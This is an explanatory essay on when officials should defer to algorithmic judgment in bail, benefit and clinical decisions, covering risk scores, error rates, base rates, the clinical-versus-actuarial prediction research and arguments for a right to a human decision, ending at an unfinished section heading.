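# When should humans defer to machine judgment in high-stakes public decisions?

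## What it means to defer to a machine

Courts, welfare agencies and health services use software to help decide who waits for trial in jail, whose benefit claims are checked and who receives care. An official defers to the software when she accepts its answer without first judging the case herself, or despite having reached a different answer. If she replaces the software's answer with a different one, she overrides it. Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. But several automated public systems have done serious harm, and people who know about both the research and these failures still disagree about whether officials or software should make the final decision.

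### A bail hearing and a benefit advance

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at an arrested person's first hearing can grant a signature bond, which requires no money up front, or set cash bail, which the person must deposit with the court before going free. In some hearings the judge also sees the output of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) describe and test in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The PSA uses nine factors covering age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines the three scores with local considerations, such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour, into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail.

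The judge makes the final decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues showed the judge the machine's recommendation in a random selection of cases, and the judge departed from it in 24.5% of them, usually to be more lenient. When the judge did not see the recommendation, the decision differed from it 30.1% of the time. Showing it therefore increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in eighteen.

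The benefit decision comes from Britain, where people who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for those of working age, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to estimate the probability that each request is fraudulent. According to the official record of the tool, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, high-risk requests go to an employee who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. The employee does not see the risk rating or learn that the model referred the request. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group to guard against staff bias. Claimants can appeal a refusal or ask again.

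DWP maintains that there is "always a human intervention and decision", which is true of refusals but not of all approvals. The same record says that some requests are "approved automatically", so some people get their money without any official looking at the request. The Wisconsin judge decides every case, sometimes with a machine's advice. The British employee decides without such advice, but only in cases that reach her through a model, another fraud control or the control sample.

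### A rule, a score and a language model

"Machine" covers at least three things here, and they go wrong in different ways.

A coded rule is a piece of law or policy written as software. An eligibility calculation, for example, works out an award from a claimant's income, rent and number of children, without forecasting anything. If the answer is wrong, either the data were wrong or the programmers misread the law, and a lawyer with the statute and the file can show which. Rules also handle matters of degree poorly. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, recounts this as a standard complaint about the rule-based "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s, whose logic dealt only in true and false.

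A statistical risk score ranks a person by the estimated chance of a future event. Its builders take past cases, choose a recorded outcome to predict, and work out which facts were associated with it. The choice of outcome matters a good deal because the records may not measure what the decision is about. A court is concerned with crime, for example, but its files record arrests. A score can also be wrong about a person even when the data and code have no faults, since the predicted event will not happen for most people with a 20% risk. The technology is often simpler than talk about AI suggests. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on criminal courts, reports that most risk tools in use rest on classical statistics. The PSA's weights seem to come from an ordinary regression, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easy. The only machine-learning system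 the review found in real use served Pennsylvania's parole board.

DWP uses software to score claimants' online messages for signs of a risk of harm, so that staff can answer the urgent ones sooner, according to its official record, *Urgent Journal Messages*. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) reports that the software looks for certain words and phrases, weights them, and flags the message if the score passes a threshold.

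Unlike a coded rule or a score, a large language model takes in the file itself (letters, medical notes, a police report) and writes a summary, a recommendation or a set of reasons. Nobody fixes in advance which facts count or how much. The same file may produce different answers on different runs, and the reasons the model gives may not reflect how it reached its answer. An official can check a coded rule against the statute and a score against its track record. Neither check is ready-made for a language model, though an agency can build a track record by running the model on many past cases with known outcomes.

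### Degrees of deference

Whatever the machine, an institution can give its answer more or less force. There are four degrees, from weakest to strongest.

1. The answer is advice, which the official may ignore. The PSA recommendation is of this kind.
2. The answer is a default, which stands unless an official overrules it. A court would have such a system if every recommended release took effect at the end of the day unless a judge objected.
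3. The answer binds. It is the decision, and a human being looks at the case only if the person affected appeals.
4. The process is fully automatic, with no official before the decision and no appeal after it. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the everyday example of a spam filter.

Who has to act for a mistake to come to light depends on how much authority the machine has. When the machine only advises, the official still has to make up her own mind. When its answer is the default, she has to notice a problem and step in. When its answer is binding, the task of catching mistakes falls to the claimant, who may be ill, in debt or unaware that anything went wrong, and under full automation it falls to nobody.

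People can defer to the same system to different degrees. When the advances model flags a request, a human decides it, but a request that no control picks out can be approved automatically. The people who benefit from a wrong approval have no reason to complain.

The degree of deference on paper may also differ from the degree in practice. An official who has the power to overrule a machine but lacks the time, context or skills to use it will tend to approve the machine's answers without examining them. Zuiderveen Borgesius concludes that many of the risks are therefore similar for fully and partly automated decisions. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, is part of the problem. A binding answer with a quick and free appeal could well leave more room for human judgment than advice that hurried staff never question.

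### Errors in a thousand cases

How much weight a machine's answer deserves depends partly on how often it is wrong and in which direction. Suppose a department uses a model to score 1,000 benefit claims, of which 200 contain a mistake. The model flags 60% of the claims with mistakes and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Claim is wrong | Claim is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the claim | 120 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) | 200 |
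| Model does not flag it | 80 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

When a model checks claims, a false positive is a correct claim that it flags, and a false negative is a wrong claim that it misses. In bail decisions, a false positive is a person detained or required to pay bail who would not have offended or missed court, and a false negative is a person released who offends or fails to appear.

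In the table, only 10% of people with correct claims get a flag. This is easy to confuse with the share of flags that go to people with correct claims, which is 40% (80 out of 200). For an official reviewing a flagged file, the second figure is the relevant one.

That number depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. If only 20 claims in a thousand are wrong, the same model catches 12 of them and flags 98 of the 980 correct ones, so 89% of its flags are mistaken. Yet its accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right, rises from 84% to 89%. A model that never flagged a claim would be 98% accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn against accuracy as a measure because, where fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a tool that always predicts good behaviour is right more than 95% of the time.

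DWP says its advances model is around three times more effective at finding fraud risk than a random control group. How often its flags are right depends on how common fraud is. If one request in five were fraudulent, three times better than chance would mean that 60 of every 100 flags were right, but if one in fifty were, only six would be. So although the figure is good evidence that the model beats random selection, it is weak evidence about whether a particular flagged claimant has done anything wrong.

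A model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often the outcome occurs. Among people it scores at 10%, about 10% should turn out to have the outcome. The model in the table would be perfectly calibrated if it gave flagged claims a 60% chance of being wrong and all others a 10% chance, since 120 of the 200 flagged claims are wrong and 80 of the 800 unflagged ones. If the same model were used in the place where only 20 claims in a thousand are wrong, only 11% of the claims it scored at 60% would be wrong. So a tool that worked in one county or for one benefit needs a fresh check in the next. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few studies of criminal risk tools report calibration.

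Good performance overall can also hide poor performance for some groups. In its fairness assessment for 2024–25, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department found that the model referred some age groups more often than claimants aged 35 to 44 although those referrals were less often correct, and it decided to retrain the model. It counted a referral as correct when an employee then refused the advance, so any mistakes by the employees carry over into the test. (A further gap in such evidence, selective labels, arises because the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone can observe.)

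### Predicting and deciding

Even when a model supplies a probability, someone has to choose the threshold above which the agency acts, and moving it reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. Suppose a lower threshold lets the model in the table catch 160 of the 200 wrong claims but also makes it flag 200 of the 800 correct ones. The department then finds 40 more errors and checks 120 more blameless claimants. Deciding whether the errors found justify the extra checks requires a value judgment, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say of thresholds generally, however much data the department has.

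The trade can be written down. Let *p* be the probability of the bad outcome, *a* the cost of a false positive and *b* the cost of a false negative. Acting has the lower expected cost when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *a*, which comes to

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If missing a wrong claim is three times as bad as checking a correct one, the department should check every claim with a risk above 25%. If jailing a harmless person is nine times as bad as releasing someone who offends, a court should detain only people whose risk of offending is above 90%. A very low threshold makes sense for messages that may signal a risk of harm, because a needless flag takes a few minutes of staff time, while missing a real warning may lead to a death. The formula is a simplification because it assumes that acting always prevents the harm, and neither bail nor a benefit check is certain to do so.

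Many tools combine a forecast with a value judgment. The PSA's three scores are forecasts, but the recommendation of cash bail also depends on someone's view of how bad missed hearings and new crimes are compared with detention. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the Dane County trial, suggested that the recommendations may be needlessly severe unless a jurisdiction considers those outcomes bad enough. A judge could therefore consistently accept every score and still reject the recommendation. Judges also weigh things that no forecast covers, such as retribution, and see things that are missing from the data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give expressions of remorse and gang tattoos as examples, but add that noise, such as a judge's own fatigue or a defendant's demeanour, can also affect judges' decisions.

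### The DWP's live test

These distinctions bear on a trial now under way at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which administers pensions and benefits for around 23 million people, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*. Since 2022, DWP has run Targeted Case Reviews of Universal Credit claims. These check whether a claimant is receiving the right amount and may uncover an overpayment, an underpayment or fraud, as the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains. In November 2026, DWP was testing an AI model that helps choose which claims to review. It said staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that some claimants could lose out, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

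The department's own figures strongly support better selection of cases for review. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) records that staff had completed 1,149,940 reviews by March 2025 and found something wrong in 21% of them. That share fell from 32% in the first year to 20% in the third, perhaps because staff first reviewed the cases most likely to contain errors. In 2024–25 alone, about 736,000 reviews found nothing wrong. A model that directed staff to the cases with errors would spare many such claimants a review.

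A review is also a burden, however the department picks the claim. In December 2026 a disabled woman said that repeated reviews had "destroyed" her life (Disability News Service, *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit*, 2026). Millions more claimants will go through the process in the coming years, according to *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026). So "staff make all the decisions" is incomplete, because staff who rely on the model's selection defer to it on who has to undergo a review and on whose errors, including underpayments, nobody will look for.

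Outsiders cannot yet fill in a table like the one above for this model. A month before the news of the test, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, what share of the referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no such figures and said the department does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This denial does not appear to cover a model that chooses claims for review, after which staff may find fraud.

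The test is one of several current uses of AI at DWP. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the advances model was still running in April 2026, five years after its launch. The National Audit Office also found that DWP was using AI to keep child maintenance payments flowing, where a mistake could delay money a family is counting on.

### Three positions

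The literature contains three answers to the question of who should have the final say. The first is to follow whichever predicts better. If a formula forecasts the outcome more accurately than officials do, its answer should normally stand, and officials who override it will mostly make things worse. The second is to keep a human deciding, because a person who may lose liberty or income is owed a decision by someone who can listen, give reasons and answer for the result. The third is to settle first whether the machine should be used at all. On this view, an agency must justify the system, test it and win public approval for it before anyone argues about how an official should treat its output in a particular case.

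## The case for following the formula

When a parole board and a formula use the same file but disagree about whether a prisoner would reoffend after release, the board cannot act on both forecasts. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, start from this kind of conflict and compare the two methods' records. They conclude from nearly seventy years of studies that the formula is usually at least as accurate, and cheaper. They argue that where liberty or treatment depends on a forecast, using the less accurate method is "not only unscientific and irrational, it is unethical".

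William Grove and Paul Meehl, psychologists at the University of Minnesota, argue that group statistics should guide decisions about individuals, despite the common objection that each person is unique. They give the example of a patient whose doctor recommends a risky operation. She asks how many people die of it, and the doctor replies that she is an individual and percentages have nothing to do with her. They argue that no patient should accept that reply, because the doctor does not know whether she will live and the frequencies are the best guide either of them has. They answer the charge that formulas are cold by saying that caring about someone means wanting the decision most likely to be good for her, and that a professional who chooses a less accurate method because it feels warmer is putting his own feelings first.

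In the board's method, which researchers call clinical judgment even outside clinics, a person combines the facts in her head. Mechanical (or actuarial) prediction combines them by a fixed rule, so the same facts always give the same answer. Both methods can use the same kinds of fact. For example, a formula can include a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn as well as a test score.

### From Burgess to Meehl

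The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of is a 1928 study of parole by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, which covered 3,000 people released from three Illinois prisons. For each person, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as age, type of offence and previous record, were favourable. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a set of long extracts from Meehl's book, includes the results for two of the prison psychiatrists who made their own predictions. When the psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 69% for the count. The psychiatrists left an unknown number of doubtful cases undecided, while Burgess's count covered everyone.

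In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared two ways of predicting the first-term grades of 162 students at Minnesota. A clerk entered each student's high school rank and aptitude score into an equation derived from an earlier group of students. Counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, saw the same two numbers along with further tests, a personality inventory and an eight-page form, and they interviewed each student. For women, the correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.70 for the equation and 0.69 for the counsellors, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For men, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.35. Meehl originally judged that the two methods did not differ significantly, but Grove and Meehl later counted the result for men as a significant win for the equation. Under either interpretation, the counsellors were no more accurate than the clerk, even with the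 interviews and extra information.

Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) brought such studies together. He counted between 16 and 20, depending on how strictly one chose them, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. He was more cautious than his later reputation suggests, and thought it too early for a sweeping generalization. Nearly all the studies predicted success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and readers knew little about how skilled the clinicians were. Some researchers had also tested a formula on the same people whose records they had used to set its weights, which makes a formula look more accurate than it is.

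By 1989 most of the earlier caution about formulas had gone. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, published in *Science* that year, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed about a hundred comparisons and found that formulas equalled or beat clinicians in virtually all of them. They said a fair test should give the clinician and the formula the same data and try the formula on new cases.

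### What the meta-analyses found

A count of wins doesn't show how large the advantage is. Researchers estimate its size with meta-analysis, which converts the results of many studies to a common scale and combines them.

Grove and Meehl summarize the largest of these reviews. The team found 136 English-language studies since the 1920s that predicted human behaviour or a matter of health both by formula and by clinicians' judgment, with 617 separate comparisons. They counted a study as a win for one method only if the median difference was at least about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. Formulas won 64 studies, clinicians won 8, and the other 64 were close to ties. The eight exceptions had no field or profession in common. Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the extra information that clinicians often had.

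*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report by Grove, Zald and colleagues, followed in 2000 and found an average advantage of about 10% for formulas. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. The well-known score of 64 to 8 is the end of the range most favourable to formulas. At the other end, formulas won about twice as often as clinicians, a clear but smaller advantage. Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview, which many of them would be especially reluctant to give up.

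Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) limited their meta-analysis to mental health practitioners and found 67 studies over 56 years. In the most rigorous group, with 48 comparisons, statistical methods increased accuracy by 13%. A companion review, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, helps interpret that figure. It covers 75 studies of whether training and experience made 4,607 clinicians more accurate. The effect was about an eighth of a standard deviation, which the researchers also reported as an increase of almost 13%. On the usual conversion, that means roughly 53 correct judgments in a hundred instead of 47. If the figure for formulas rests on the same arithmetic, as seems likely, replacing a clinician with a formula brought a real but small improvement in predictions, about the same as replacing a novice with an experienced clinician.

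The gap can be much wider. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
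| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organizations and often had more information than the formula used, yet the formula's correlation with job performance is more than 50% higher than theirs. But the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest estimate of how the formulas would do on new applicants, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not outperform them on any. In one small study of 38 students, faculty ratings did better than the formula (0.74 versus 0.54).

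### Why the formula does better

People are often good at noticing facts but poor at combining them. In one study described in Meehl's book, skilled readers of case files rated several features of each client from a first interview. A crude index of those ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with the client's later progress in a new group of 47. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity, and they did not agree with one another.

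The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates the reasons. A judge looks at an uncertain outcome through a set of facts, as if through a lens. Researchers fit one formula to the real outcomes, to find how the facts ought to count, and another to the judge's own predictions, to find how she makes them count. Her accuracy is then approximately

accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ

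*G* measures how well her weights match the best ones. *R*ₑ measures how predictable the outcome is, meaning how accurate the best formula would be. *R*ₛ measures her consistency, meaning how closely her predictions follow her usual weights. All three are correlations.

If a parole officer's weights are nearly right (*G* = 0.9), the outcome is only moderately predictable (*R*ₑ = 0.6) and she is fairly consistent (*R*ₛ = 0.7), her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.38. A formula that applied her own weights every time would have the same *G* and *R*ₑ but a consistency of 1, so its accuracy would be 0.54. The best possible formula would reach 0.60. Most of her shortfall therefore comes from inconsistency, which accounts for 0.16 of it, while her imperfect weights account for only 0.06.

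This leaves out anything she sees that a weighted sum of the facts can't capture. The full equation adds a second term for it, *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²), where *C* is the correlation between the part of her judgment that her formula misses and the part of the outcome that the best formula misses. If her departures from her usual weights reflect real insight, *C* is positive and some of her inconsistency makes her more accurate. In this example, *C* would have to be about 0.28 for her to match the formula built from her own judgments. Kuncel and colleagues report that *C* is typically zero or very small in earlier research.

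So a model of a judge should be more accurate than the judge, and in practice it is. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to say from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's answers without using the correct diagnoses, and every formula was more accurate than the clinician it was based on. Grove and Meehl call the effect small but robust, and cite a review that found it in 15 studies. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann found the same effect in a later meta-analysis, and correcting for measurement error increased the models' success.

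Practice helps people overcome inconsistency only if they learn how their predictions turned out. Because of selective labels, a parole board never learns what a prisoner it kept in prison would have done, though the same gap affects the data behind a formula. Even good feedback has not helped much. In another study, Goldberg told judges immediately whether each answer was right, for 861 trials, and their accuracy still did not come close to that of a simple sum of a few test scores. Grove and Meehl add that a statistician can also learn whatever a person learns from her mistakes and put it into the formula, which will then apply it every time.

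### Equal weights and the size of the sample

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes argued that a formula can predict well even if nobody has calculated exactly how much each fact should count. It is often enough to choose relevant facts, put them on the same scale, make sure each counts in the right direction and add them up.

Suppose two facts about a person have correlations of 0.4 and 0.2 with reoffending, and 0.3 with each other. The best formula gives the first fact more than four times the weight of the second, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.41 with reoffending. A formula that weights the facts equally reaches 0.37. A person who scores high on one fact tends to score high on the other, so shifting weight between them changes the ranking less than one would expect. Equal weights also need no past data, so chance patterns in a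 small sample cannot distort them.

In a study of graduate admissions by Dawes that Kuncel and colleagues include, a formula used applicants' test scores, their grades and the quality of their undergraduate college. Its correlation with later success was 0.40, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's average rating, although the committee's figure is based on just 23 students. Calculated weights help somewhat. Grove and Meehl found that formulas using them did better than simple sums, as one would expect when there are enough data to calculate the weights well.

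A public agency can build a formula without a statistician or thousands of old files, though lacking them is a common excuse for not using one. It can ask its experienced staff which five or six facts matter, write them down and count how many apply to each person. Grove and Meehl expect a rule built from the staff's pooled opinions to do at least as well as the staff do now. The agency can also check the rule by having a clerk tally its hits and misses.

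### Noise between officials

The lens model deals with one judge's inconsistency. Officials also differ from one another, so a claimant's outcome can depend on which official gets the file. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call both kinds of unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be the same "noise". Executives at an insurance company they studied expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

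Noise does not cancel out merely because some people get too much and others too little. Each is a separate mistake. If one measures error by its square, so that large mistakes count for more than small ones, then

average squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the judgments. Suppose a disabled man needs 20 hours of home care a week. The officials who might assess him would give him 19 hours on average, but their answers vary with a standard deviation of 4. Their average squared error is 1 + 16 = 17. A formula that always gives him 18 hours is further out on average and yet has a squared error of only 4.

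Supporters of this argument do not always stress that a formula can be biased enough to do worse than the officials. If the formula gave him 15 hours, its squared error would be 25 and he would be better off with the officials. Everyone else with the same facts would also get five hours too few, with no chance of being assigned a more generous official. A formula removes noise entirely, so an agency has to measure the formula's bias to know whether it is an improvement.

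### The broken leg

Meehl supplied the most famous exception to his rule. In his example, a formula predicts that a professor has an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the researcher then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is immobile in a hip cast. The researcher should drop the 84% estimate, because the broken leg outweighs everything else. The formula's designers left out broken legs because they are rare. Grove and Meehl accept that there may be many different rare facts like this, which together could affect a good number of people.

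They deny that this gives professionals a general licence to overrule the formula. Suppose a caseworker and a formula each make a yes-or-no prediction in 1,000 cases and disagree in 200. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so if the formula is right in 100 more cases overall, it was right in 150 of the disagreements and the caseworker in 50. When she thought she had seen a broken leg, she was wrong three times out of four. She may remember doing better, because the 50 cases in which she would have prevented a mistake are more memorable than the 150 in which she would have made one.

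Grove and Meehl conclude from such arithmetic that clinicians tend to be wrong when they depart from the formula. That conclusion is too strong for the 64 studies that found the two about equally accurate. If the caseworker and the formula are equally accurate overall, each was right in 100 of the 200 disagreements, so overruling the formula neither helped nor harmed on average.

Grove and Meehl admit that most disagreements with the formula probably come from the clinician's unreliable weighting of ordinary facts rather than from special circumstances. Real broken legs could be a small group in which she is usually right, hidden in the average by a much larger group in which she is usually wrong. In that case the best policy would be to follow the formula by default and overrule it only on very clear grounds. Grove and Meehl called this possibility an important question for research and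 knew of no study that had addressed it. Studies of how officials treat a machine's advice have since taken it up. Meehl's book contains one early hint, from fourteen counsellors who predicted the grades of 543 new students. When a counsellor knew the formula's prediction before making his own, the result tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, though the difference was of borderline significance.

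Grove and Meehl find the cast convincing because it is nearly certain both that the professor is wearing it and that a person in a hip cast does not go to the cinema. People who overrule a forecast of behaviour can rarely be this sure of both the fact they cite and what it implies. A benefits official can be if she finds that the undeclared income behind a fraud flag belongs to another man with the same name. An impression that the claimant sounded honest on the telephone would not be enough, because she may have misread him and the link between sounding honest and being honest is weak.

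### Where the evidence is thinner

The research covers many fields, but unevenly. Grove and Meehl mention parole violation, violence, business failure, college grades, kinds of jaundice and football results, but not benefit claims. Much of the rest is psychiatry and psychology. Research on judges' bail decisions mostly came later and has its own difficulties. In medicine, it can be misleading to call either rules or doctors better overall. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) compares such rules with doctors' judgment, and the reviewers concluded that the differences probably arose because the two set different thresholds for a positive diagnosis. Which is preferable then depends on how harmful each kind of error is for the disease in question.

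The formulas also depend heavily on the experts they outperform. Burgess relied on expert opinion to decide which facts were favourable. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) illustrates the general method with heart disease, where researchers ask doctors which features of an electrocardiogram they look at and then fit a statistical model to those features. In one of the most lopsided results, from 1941, a scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock correctly identified 90% of those who went into remission, while psychiatrists identified 52%. Most of the scale's 30 items were psychiatric judgments. These studies therefore support using a formula to combine the facts, but they don't support an agency that dismisses the people who supply those facts or builds a formula from whatever its databases happen to hold.

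In a majority of the 136 studies, clinicians had everything the formula used and more, and in none did they have less. Critics sometimes suspect that the experts nevertheless had less to work with than they normally would. Goldberg's clinicians, for example, saw test profiles but never met a patient. Grove and Meehl also excluded some comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict, since they might have skipped the hardest cases. This makes for a fair comparison between two ways of combining facts. But an official who is unsure can often adjourn, telephone an employer or ask for another document, and a comparison that requires an answer in every case does not measure whether she knows when to do so.

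In almost half of these studies, the formula and human judgment were about equally accurate. Grove and Meehl count these ties in favour of the formula because it usually costs less. Meehl once estimated that deciding about a patient through a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision. This is a good reason to prefer the formula if accuracy and money are all that matter. Someone who thinks that a prisoner is owed a hearing before a person who can answer him will want to know how much accuracy is lost by relying on human judgment. In the tied studies, very little was lost.

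## The case for a human decision

Catherine Taylor applied for federal housing assistance in Arkansas and failed an automated background check. The check had flagged her by mistake, and the error was found only because one official took the trouble to investigate. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and treats it as perhaps the most powerful example in favour of such a right, though he goes on to reject the right itself.

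People who defend a right to a human decision can accept that formulas usually predict better than officials. They claim that the state owes a person something besides the most accurate answer, though they disagree about what. A 2026 paper, *The right to human decision*, distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a human decide instead, and a right to keep machines out of some decisions altogether. It lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed such a right.

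Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks the remedy for a flawed machine is a better machine. People already choose the data and the target of every such tool, so he argues that a right to a human decision is meaningful only if a human must review the case after the machine has classified the person. Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania largely agrees in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, but makes exceptions for fundamental value choices and one-of-a-kind cases. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it ironic that lawmakers insist on human involvement most where the stakes are highest, despite good evidence for automation in such fields. Solove and Matsumi (2023), however, argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so the flaws of human judgment do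 not by themselves justify replacing it.

A fair way to test the arguments for a human decision is to assume that the machine makes fewer mistakes and see how much of each argument still holds.

### Judging the individual case

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford defends human discretion as a means to individual justice, the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits, without generalizing from others. A statistical model cannot do this, because it gives the same score to everyone with the same recorded facts. If two claimants missed an appointment and one was in hospital, a model with no data on hospital stays will treat them alike. The argument also depends on an official noticing the difference and giving it the right weight.

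In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka says she deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". She also claims that probabilities give no information about an individual case, but Grove and Meehl's example of a patient facing a risky operation shows that this can't be right.

Huq replies that good human judgment also relies on generalizations, and that designers can give a machine facts about the individual. The state already requires seatbelts and vaccines based on population-wide evidence, and he sees no reason to demand a different kind of evidence for a prediction about bail or parole.

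He finds the argument more persuasive when the state assigns blame for something in the past. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue now, but he would make the same bet if it were another color. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has evidence that depends on the screen's actual color.

A fraud score is often like the owner's bet. If a claimant's score is high because of her age, rent and postcode, it would be high whether or not she had lied. A department that fined people on the score alone would give her no reason to be honest. Huq answers that deterrence is the state's interest, not the claimant's. But the claimant can still object that she could not have cleared herself by acting differently. However accurate the score is on average, it can justify checking her claim without justifying a finding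 that she committed fraud.

### Notice, reasons and a hearing

In American law, due process usually requires the state to tell a person what it proposes to do and give her a chance to respond before it takes away her liberty or property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a welfare agency cut off someone's benefits. Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation was undermining these protections. People received notices that did not explain the decision, hearing officers trusted the computer too much, and programmers changed policy while turning it into code, without consulting the public. She proposed remedies including audit trails, which record the rules and facts behind each decision, and a requirement that hearing officers explain in detail why they relied on the computer's answer.

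Her argument assumes that people cannot dispute a decision without knowing why it was made, and that they often know things the agency does not. Both premises are plausible, and neither requires the machine to be less accurate overall than an official. Taylor, for example, knew that the check was wrong about her, even if it was right about nearly everyone else.

Huq accepts that such cases are troubling but denies that human review would reduce the total number of mistakes. He points to federal sentencing, where differences between judges rose sharply, and in some places almost doubled, after the Supreme Court made binding guidelines advisory in 2005. That is good evidence of more noise, though he acknowledges that nobody can say which disparities are unjustified without a view of what punishment is for.

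Appeals to a human official do not necessarily reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose a machine refuses 200 claims, 40 of them wrongly, and everyone appeals to an official who is right four times in five. She restores 32 of the 40 valid claims but also grants 32 of the 160 invalid ones. The agency has paid for 200 hearings, and the total number of mistakes is still 40.

Huq's objection is weaker if the two kinds of mistake are not equally bad. If refusing an eligible family is three times as bad as paying an ineligible one, the hearings cut the harm from 120 units to 56. The objection is also weaker if wrongly refused claimants are more likely to appeal. If 30 of the 40 wrongly refused claimants appeal, but only 40 of the other 160 do, the same official reduces the number of mistakes from 40 to 24. Huq doubts that appeals will separate the two groups this well, because whether people appeal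 may depend more on their money and education than on the merits of their claims. An agency can test this by checking a sample of uncontested refusals.

He also sees little for a hearing to add where the law makes only a fixed list of facts relevant. But Taylor needed a false result corrected, not a new kind of fact considered, and a fixed rule applied to false information gives a false answer. He also thinks that if a tool lacks important data, the agency should improve the tool instead of correcting its decisions one at a time. It should, but later improvements don't help an applicant who needs housing now. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to contest decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to regulation of the system as a whole. The two can help each other, since successful appeals show an agency where its data are wrong.

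The duty to give reasons includes explaining the individual decision. Huq notes that officials often act without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that a tool's designers had reasons for building it as they did. The designers' reasons may explain why missed payments count against claimants in general, but a claimant also needs to know which payments she is supposed to have missed.

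This argument therefore still holds if machines become more accurate. But a machine can make the original decision as long as people get an explanation they can understand and can appeal to someone with the power to change the result.

### Respect for the person judged

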